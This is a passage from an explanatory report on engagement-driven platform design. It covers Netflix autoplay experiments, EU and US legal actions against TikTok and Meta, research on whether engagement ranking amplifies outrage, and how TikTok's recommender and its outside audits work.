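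Netflix's records also can't show whether anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax and fall asleep, and others kept it on in the background while gaming or crocheting. If someone dozes off, autoplay can add an episode to their total that they never watched. Some of the minutes saved were probably ones when nobody was watching.

### Did viewers want the extra episodes?

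Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. But 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, and all of them had autoplay on.

Afterward, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. One participant wanted to stay in bed instead of looking for the remote. Another had noticed that pressing the button three times meant this was the third episode.

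Under the definition in Allcott and colleagues' policy brief, autoplay seems to be addictive for the third of this group who would choose to go without it, and merely engaging for the half who would keep it. The true share who would rather go without it may be higher, because the researchers excluded anyone who had already turned autoplay off. Some participants also said they turned it back on only to restore their old settings, and participants didn't know how much less the group had watched when they made their choices.

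This is better evidence of an attention exploit than the headline tests, because it combines a random change with some information about what people wanted afterward. The recommender contributed little to the effect, since participants spent 86% of their viewing time on series, where the next item is usually the next episode.

In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 Americans and found that autoplay and recommendations mostly undermined their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. In 13 design sessions, people preferred interfaces that gave them more control when they had opened YouTube for a specific purpose. The same feature could therefore be helpful or annoying depending on why someone opened YouTube.

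Infinite scroll has weaker evidence behind it. Schaffner and colleagues name it as a feature whose influence researchers still need to quantify.

### Notifications, limits and friction

Netflix has tested push notifications, such as a message that a particular show is out, on about 2,000 members. Each day for about a week, it randomly chose which members would get one. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyzes the test and reports a strong positive effect on engagement. That effect doesn't show whether members welcomed the messages, though someone waiting for a new season may well have.

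The reanalysis demonstrates a way to stop tests early without mistaking a chance result for a real improvement, an error Upworthy's editors risked making. Netflix wants such methods partly because they let it move on to the next idea sooner. Running more tests in the same time makes the company more effective at optimizing, even if its ideas don't improve.

Some tools that help people stop work much better than others. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use substantially, but participants usually couldn't override them on the spot. The platforms' own tools tend to be weaker. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's time-management tools are easy to dismiss and add little friction. Michigan Public (2026) reports that American states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting a "Take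 a Break" reminder that very few teenagers used.

People who use an app more than they want may still not turn on a tool that adds breaks, because they don't know it exists or expect to ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose tracking changes in uptake rather than its level. If more users choose to add breaks as a platform tunes its feed for engagement, that suggests the tuning is adding time users don't want.

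Encouragement to stop can also backfire, as the celebrity bedtime videos did in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

### European findings against TikTok and Meta

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalized recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It based these findings partly on TikTok's internal data and documents.

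The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. It says the findings do not determine the outcome of the investigation.

The findings against Facebook and Instagram, also preliminary, followed on July 10. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, reports that the Commission told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Meta has a right to respond before the Commission decides. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue, about $12 billion.

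### American verdicts and appeals

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. On June 9, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

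A Florida teenager brought the next test case. YouTube settled first, and TikTok reached a confidential settlement by June 30 (Stan 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*), leaving Meta and Snap to face a trial planned for July. Confidential settlements don't show whether a design caused harm.

In the first phase of New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury in March ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The jury found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about the sexual exploitation of minors on its services. In the second phase, a judge on August 6 ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*).

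Prosecutors had also asked the judge for fundamental changes to rein in addictive features. The changes Ortutay and Yu describe are milder. Meta must display information about its safety tools, improve how it estimates users' ages, and create a way for schools to report users who may be under 13. Meta said it would appeal and keep defending itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts".

Many other cases depend on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The companies argued that it gave them immunity. CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reported that a federal appeals court denied their appeal on August 10, allowing thousands of lawsuits to proceed. But the court ruled only that it lacked jurisdiction to hear the appeal at that stage, so it didn't decide whether Section 230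 covers a platform's design.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In the largest case, a group of states sued Meta in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the lawsuit before trial in June 2026, because the two sides disputed facts about deception and harmful design. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), the trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18 with four of the states, which were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. Mosseri testified in defense of Meta's record on child safety.

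Meta settled during the second week. On August 26, Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. Meta will pay the multistate group between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. The often-quoted total of $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains.

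The main changes apply to users under 18 by default. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during the school day
- no displayed counts of likes or reactions

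Teenagers can also choose a feed that isn't personalized. They can turn off autoplay, and parents can make either choice the default, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy campaign group. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes, so the deadline falls in early 2027.

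The settlement doesn't establish that Meta's design harmed anyone. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta admits no wrongdoing and that individuals and school districts can still sue. About 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments. Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely that was, since neither company is a party to the settlement. The Daily Journal reports that she was also concerned about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts.

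Campaigners object that the settlement does not change Meta's basic incentives. EPIC points out that Meta can still use behavioral data to work out how to keep people on its apps. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that capturing young people's attention is how an advertising business is supposed to work.

They are right that the settlement rules out some designs without changing what the search optimizes for. Meta can still test other designs that increase use within the permitted two hours. But a hard time limit constrains any recommender, however good. The Netflix experiment also suggests that a feature can add a lot of viewing even when the recommender plays little part.

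### Is it addiction?

Regulators and plaintiffs speak of addiction and compulsive use. Clinicians use "addiction" to mean a disorder in which someone loses control over a behavior and continues it despite serious harm. The main American psychiatric manual includes gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization recognizes both gambling and gaming disorders, but neither includes a disorder for social media. Economists use the word more loosely. Allcott and colleagues, for example, define "digital addiction" as habit-forming use that people would choose in advance to reduce.

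Experiments provide reasonable evidence of addiction in the economists' sense, at least among people who volunteer for such studies. They don't show that most users have a clinical disorder. Nearly all the Netflix participants felt in control of their viewing, and people who feel that way don't sound like addicts.

The European Commission's wording is also stronger than some of the evidence it mentions. The Commission says that constantly rewarding users with new content shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", but claims only that this *may* lead to compulsive behavior. Opening an app often or using it late at night could be signs of compulsion, but people who simply enjoy the app would do the same. To tell compulsion from enjoyment, a regulator would need to know whether users had tried to cut back or wished they had stopped sooner.

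Critics' second objection is that effects attributed to design actually come from content. Nobody, they argue, would scroll for hours through an endless feed of dull posts. If the posts are what keep people watching, then changing how the feed scrolls would accomplish little, and holding a platform liable for its design would in effect punish it for what users post, which is why the distinction matters so much under Section 230.

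Experiments can separate the effects of design and content by changing a feature while keeping the content the same. The autoplay study gave both groups the same catalog and found a difference in viewing time. Content and design probably reinforce each other, because autoplay adds more time when the next episode is worth watching.

The critics have a stronger case when they question the evidence of harm. Schaffner and colleagues measured viewing time but not sleep, mood or schoolwork. The deactivation studies found only small gains in well-being, but the harm from design could be larger than those gains, because quitting a platform also takes away things people value.

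Even if the average effect is small, a minority could also be seriously harmed, since self-control problems vary widely between people. The California jury considered the health of one young woman, and its verdict could be right about her even if the same features do most users little harm.

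## Does ranking for engagement amplify outrage?

If content keeps people scrolling as much as design does, it matters which content ranking favors. Critics often say that ranking for engagement favors outrage. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who said in 2021 that a company optimizing for likes, reshares and comments would keep "prioritizing polarizing, hateful content".

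The charge that ranking for engagement amplifies outrage combines three claims: that hostile posts get more engagement, that ranking therefore shows people more of them, and that seeing them changes people. Each claim needs its own test, because hostile posts could draw extra replies but be too rare to matter, or fill a feed without changing anyone's opinions.

### Do hostile posts get more engagement?

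Several observational studies have found that emotional and hostile tweets get more engagement. But people who enjoy angry posts may follow angrier accounts, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the engagement hostility causes. An experiment that hides hostile posts from randomly chosen users is a better test.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this with a browser extension that 742 people installed, mostly after seeing Twitter ads. The extension recorded their normal use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text from the treatment group. Text counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies the group would have seen.

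An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day (9%), and participants saw 27% fewer Facebook ads. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

No posts were hidden from the control group, so some of the drop could come from having less to read. Hiding a random 7% of posts from a third group would have tested this. Instead, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment on 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing.

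*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found weaker effects on X. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that used a language model to find political posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

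Users shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. Users shown more hostile posts liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48%. Both differences were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the version of the study later published in *Science*, users shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

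Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that people respond to politics more than to hostility. Politics probably doesn't explain the result of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, though, because hiding toxic text barely changed the mix of topics. The two teams also removed different content, since a post can be rude without being partisan. Hostility probably adds engagement, but the measured effect is only about a minute a day.

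### Does ranking show people more hostility?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. The researchers collected two sets of tweets for each user. One was the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed (a reverse-chronological feed). Users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

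The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward a political out-group (by 0.24). Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed out-group hostility, compared with 38%. Ranking amplified hostility, but hostility was already common in tweets from the accounts people had chosen to follow.

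An independent audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that Twitter amplified emotional and toxic tweets. Both audits may understate the long-run effect because a ranked feed influences whom people follow and what creators write, so the chronological feed already reflects some of its influence.

Outside researchers can't control Twitter's algorithm, but Bluesky, a similar platform, lets anyone build a feed. William Brady and co-authors randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

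Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterward. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts alone. Because the researchers built the feeds themselves, this is the clearest evidence that ranking for engagement, rather than some other feature of a company's algorithm, increases outrage.

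Facebook's ranking apparently promoted uncivil content but reduced content from untrustworthy sources. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election. Facebook users then saw less uncivil content, but users of both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

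*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest experiment, conducted with a TikTok-like Indian platform that has about 200 million users. Two million randomly chosen users received randomly selected posts, while six million kept the normal ranking. Kalra counted a post as toxic if the platform classed it as political and Google's software rated it as abusive, a method meant to capture attacks on India's Muslim minority.

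Users with the normal ranking viewed an average of 247 posts in a month, 19 of them toxic. Random delivery cut toxic views by 27% and all views by 14%, which implies that the toxic share fell from about 7.7% to 6.5%. Roughly half of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing fewer posts overall, and half from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they viewed. Kalra describes the random posts as a draw from an average user's feed, so if ranking had already made that feed more toxic, the comparison understates ranking's effect.

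Random delivery had opposite effects on different users, which the averages hide. Among users who had previously seen toxic posts most often, it cut toxic views by 49%, from 38 a month to about 19. Their total viewing fell by 23%, so reduced use explains only part of the drop, and the toxic share of what they saw must have fallen by about a third. Among users who had previously seen toxic posts least often, toxic views rose from 10 to 13, so the platform's ranking had been filtering out some toxic posts for them.

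### Does seeing hostility change people?

Piccardi and colleagues asked participants how warmly they felt toward the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Each shift is about as large as three years of the long-run change in how American partisans feel about each other.

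These estimates are imprecise. The effect of reducing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The two groups' feelings moved by similar amounts even though one saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more, which is odd if the effect depends on how much exposure changes. Surveys inside the feed also found that anger changed by about 5 points out of 100, but no clear emotional effect remained after the experiment.

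In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or would probably appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

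On average, the alternatives reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they rated their own party lower. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing people's phone feeds too might have a larger effect.

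The alternatives cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but raised use of X by 0.32. If X's ranking had already maximized time spent, replacing it should not have increased use. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, so making a feed less polarizing doesn't necessarily make it more pleasant.

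In 2020 experiments with Meta, Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but had no detectable effect on polarization or political opinions. In companion experiments on Facebook, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on these attitudes.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* objects to these null results because Facebook introduced emergency ranking changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The normal feed in the experiment therefore contained less misinformation than usual, making it a poor stand-in for Facebook's ranking at other times. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, object more generally that experiments on platform features usually need the platform's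 cooperation, which companies rarely give.

Another objection is that turning ranking off may not undo its earlier effects. To test this, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter of the users had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

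Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Hostility between the parties did not change significantly in either case.

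Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following such accounts after it was turned off. That could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect, since most participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to ranking. The researchers adjusted for demographic differences but couldn't rule out other differences, such as a stronger desire for control.

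This experiment is relevant to the premise that what holds for attention carries over to judgment, because a more engaging feed also changed opinions. But it doesn't show that maximizing engagement requires changing opinions. The effect depended on what was popular on X in 2023 and perhaps on the preferences of X's owner, and it seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents. The researchers also didn't test whether people would drop their new opinions after learning how X had selected the posts.

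Hostile feeds might also teach people that hostility is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people, using simulated feeds. Ranking for engagement made participants overestimate how normal it was to post moralized, emotional political content, and this was linked to a greater intention to post it themselves.

Field studies have found conflicting effects on users' behavior. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text, the average toxicity of what people wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. On Bluesky, the engagement feed made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. It also made them worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, though Northwestern and Kellogg Insight differ on whether people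 overestimated or underestimated this.

### Is ranking just giving people what they want?

The rival explanation is that some people want hostile content and ranking only helps them find it. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that average exposure to problematic content is low and that algorithms are not largely responsible for it.

Kalra's experiment offers the strongest support for this explanation. Under random delivery, people shared 20% fewer toxic posts but were 18% more likely to share a toxic post they had viewed. Someone who wants a couple of such posts a week to forward to friends would also share a larger fraction when fewer appear. The keenest users went looking for posts the feed no longer showed them and reported spending more time on other platforms.

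In Kalra's model, a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only an estimated 0.16%. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, with estimates precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points. These results suggest that ranking had mostly served users' existing tastes. They don't show that users endorse those tastes, because Kalra observed what users viewed and shared but didn't ask whether they were glad to have seen the posts.

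Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in the ranked and chronological feeds. Users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall. But they rated the ranked political tweets, which were angrier than the chronological ones, 0.18 standard deviations lower. In Twitter's internal experiments, the ranked feed had increased time on the platform. Together, these results fit the definition of an attention exploit, though the drop in approval is small and Milli and colleagues didn't measure time spent on the political tweets.

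Some people engage with a post because they object to it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the values 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values X's algorithm amplified were negatively correlated with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a replication found a slight match for Republicans.

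Users' likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched their values, while their replies showed almost no such pattern. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users reply to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible but untested. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's 2023 weights counted a reply as 27 likes. If everything else counted as a like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. The engagement data came from only 149 people.

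Engagement ranking may also show people outrage because other users engage with it. Hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with toxic or moralized posts, yet the engagement feed showed participants more of them. Kellogg Insight attributes this to small groups that do most of the posting and engaging with extreme content, because engagement-based algorithms spread whatever those groups respond to. After the election, people using the feed that limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than those using the engagement feed. On the Indian platform, by contrast, ranking showed hostile posts mainly to people who had watched them before. Whether a minority's taste shapes everyone's feed probably depends on how closely the feed follows each person's own behavior.

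People don't reject all hostility on reflection, either. In the survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, but found a profane post more entertaining. They also seemed to want extra payment to read more hateful posts, but not more profane ones.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The ten highest-rated tweets contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's selection. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, which suggests that many readers deliberately prefer to see them. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues found that favoritism by race and religion was stronger in what the feed ranked highly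 than in what people said they wanted.

That preference may not be strong. Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favor of tweets without out-group hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without replacing any tweet with one the user had rated lower.

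## How effective is TikTok's recommender, and why?

TikTok's "For You" feed relies mainly on an interest graph, a map of which people respond to which kinds of content. It depends much less than Facebook's or X's feed on a social graph, a map of who follows whom. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) calls TikTok's distribution of content purely algorithmic, whereas relationships between users play an important role on other social platforms.

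The difference is clearest for new users. A feed of followed accounts is empty until they follow someone, and if they follow friends who post about golf, it shows them golf. Suppose a new TikTok user skips the dance clips but finishes two videos about restoring old tools. Many people who finished those videos also finished videos about clock repair, so TikTok shows the user a clock repair video, even though they follow nobody and have never searched for the topic.

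New creators don't need followers to reach viewers. Boeker and Urman describe a theory that TikTok shows each new video to a small group of users, then to larger and larger groups as long as it collects enough likes, views, shares and comments. This theory is an outside researcher's reconstruction, though it resembles ordinary exploration, in which a recommender shows new items to some users to learn how they respond.

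Following an account still has some effect on what TikTok shows a user. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi et al., 2024) found that followed accounts supplied 30% of the videos in the 40 most personalized feeds in its sample, compared with 2% in the 40 least personalized.

### A conventional formula

In December 2021, the *New York Times* described "TikTok Algo 101", a document that TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written for nontechnical colleagues. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. According to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*, it had already been circulating publicly for a year under another name. *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives the formula:

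score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The *Times* didn't define the terms, but each P is apparently the predicted probability of a behavior, E is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok puts on the corresponding behavior. If so, the equation is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses. None of the four terms covers complaints or whether viewers were glad to have seen a video. The full version may include both, since Gizmodo quotes the engineers' warning that the equation is "highly simplified".

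The engineers said the main goal was to increase daily active users, which they expected to achieve through time spent in the app and repeat visits. They suggested that the recommender might favor creators the user has watched before and, to avoid boredom, penalize categories the user has already seen that day. It also penalizes videos that openly ask for likes. The boredom penalty gives up a little predicted engagement now to keep people interested later, so it is a hand-written rule that does some of what reinforcement learning would do.

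Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the *Times*, called the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed TikTok's advantage to enormous amounts of data, highly engaged users and a setting where people accept recommendations (quoted in FlowingData, *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data*, 2021). The technology writer Eugene Wei also complained in *Seeing Like an Algorithm* that the hype had made the algorithm seem exotic.

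### Training within minutes

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has published more detail about how it trains recommenders. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that a user's interests can change within minutes, while a model trained in occasional large batches keeps relying on old behavior.

The system trains continuously. It creates training examples by matching each click or like with the data the software used when it showed the item. A training copy of the model learns from these examples and, about once a minute, sends updates to the copy that serves users. The model takes up several terabytes, so each of these updates contains only the entries that have changed. If the entries for 100,000 users and items change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes. The parts of the network that all users share change more slowly, and the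 system updates them once a day.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of frequent updates on a public dataset of ad clicks, using a score called AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one. A model that never learned from the newest two days of data scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66%, and every half hour to 79.80%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. That improvement is surprisingly large compared with the public result, and it concerns predictions about ads, not how long people watch videos.

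TikTok probably uses a system similar to Monolith, but Liu and colleagues' paper on Monolith doesn't establish this. They mention ranking short videos as a use for such systems, but the only product they name is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance offers to other businesses. Many accounts nonetheless treat Monolith as TikTok's recommender.

Although TikTok's recommender trains quickly, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found that its recommendations did not reflect actions users had just taken. One reason may be that TikTok's website loads about 30 videos in advance, as Boeker and Urman noticed in 2021.

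### Why short videos teach a model quickly

TikTok fills the screen with one video at a time, so almost anything the viewer does is a response to that video, and the recommender doesn't have to correct for an item's position on the screen. On a page of thumbnails or posts, it is hard to determine whether someone rejected an item or never looked at it.

Short videos produce these responses quickly, as *What Makes TikTok Tick* points out. Someone who finishes every video responds to 240 fifteen-second videos an hour, but only 6 ten-minute ones.

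Suppose a user finishes 60% of cooking videos and 40% of other videos, and one video in ten is about cooking. The software needs to show about 25 cooking videos to distinguish that preference from chance with reasonable confidence, which means showing about 250 videos. That takes just over an hour with fifteen-second videos and about 42 hours with ten-minute ones.

This calculation somewhat exaggerates TikTok's advantage. Finishing a ten-minute video is stronger evidence of interest than finishing a fifteen-second one, and YouTube also learns from the thumbnails people ignore. Any recommender can also make up for limited data on one user by drawing on what similar users liked. Still, the calculation shows how an ordinary model's recommendations could seem uncannily accurate after one evening of use.

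### Bots and donated histories

Outside researchers have tested TikTok mainly with sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users with chosen interests. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* created over 100 of them and gave them interests such as yoga, forestry and extreme sports. TikTok identified most of the interests in less than two hours. According to *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures You Out*, it needed only the time each bot spent on each video.

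Boeker and Urman ran a more controlled audit that summer, using pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair scrolled through the feed at the same speed, but only one liked videos, followed creators or watched some videos for longer. The effect of that behavior was how much more the two feeds differed than the feeds of identical bots would. Following creators had the strongest influence, ahead of liking videos and watching them for longer.

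Bots don't have real tastes, so other researchers asked people to donate the viewing histories that European law entitles them to request from TikTok. Vombatkere and colleagues used the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 users to estimate how often TikTok exploits interests it has already detected. They counted a video as exploiting a known interest if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one the user had recently liked or watched to the end.

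Slightly more than half the videos matched. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still matched by chance, so they estimated that between 30% and 50% of the videos were personalized. If 20% of unpersonalized videos match by chance, a feed in which half the videos match would be about 37.5% personalized. Five bots that behaved at random had a match rate of 31%.

A video recommended because similar users enjoyed it is personalized, even if it shares no hashtag with anything the viewer has watched, so the rest of the feed isn't necessarily exploration. Videos that share a hashtag can also have unrelated topics. Masood and colleagues show two videos tagged #reddye, one about hair and the other about food coloring.

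Vombatkere and colleagues also concluded that likes and follows drive personalization most. Users with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos, while those with the least personalized feeds liked 3%. But the researchers used likes and follows to decide which videos counted as personalized, so this comparison is partly circular.

Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same collection earlier in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, examining 9.2 million views by 347 people. The participants' average daily use doubled after 80 days, and they liked more videos over time. But the share of videos they watched to the end stayed flat, at only about 45%.

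A recommender that kept getting better at choosing videos should raise that share. Perhaps TikTok learns most of what it can early on, or perhaps its model is optimized for total time, even if users skip many videos. The growth in use could also come from habit rather than better recommendations. The donors had kept using TikTok, so the sample would miss people who tried it and lost interest.

Masood and colleagues came closer to an experiment by having 68 people browse TikTok for two ten-minute sessions and secretly hiding a few randomly chosen videos in one of them. Users' experience quickly got worse in that session. Random removal shouldn't change the average quality of the remaining videos, so the order seems to matter. They also found that people liked changes of topic, which fits the boredom penalty in "Algo 101".

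Individual reactions remained hard to predict. Using a detailed analysis of each video's content, the team could predict with 70% accuracy whether a user would watch more than 10% of it. TikTok has far more data and presumably does better, but a feed can succeed without being right about every video because viewers can skip a bad recommendation with one swipe.

### The audits reproduce poorly

In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat the earlier bot audits (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). Boeker and Urman's published code was missing some essential parts, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. TikTok had also changed, and ads now made up about a quarter of what the bots saw. TikTok banned five bots during the study and 15 more afterward.

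This time, watching had the strongest effect, ahead of following and liking. Watching a video four times had a much larger effect than watching it once or twice. When the bots used likes, the share of videos on their chosen topics fell at first and started to rise only after about 1,000 videos.

TikTok may have changed its recommender, but the new results are also fragile. When the researchers requested the bots' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, as they were for real people who used only the website. The recommender may therefore never have received those signals. And watching made the bots' feeds only 1% to 2% less similar to those of their control bots.

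Bots in different countries saw almost entirely different content by one measure, but content that was around 65% similar by a looser one. Mosnar and colleagues also report that about 36% of videos matched their bots' interests, within the earlier range of 30% to 50%. The agreement is weak evidence, because their list included broad terms such as "fun" and "love", and they accepted partial matches, so "cat" would presumably match "education".

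The finding that TikTok can personalize a feed from viewing time alone has held up best. Precise rankings of how much likes and follows influence the feed have not held up.

### The American version

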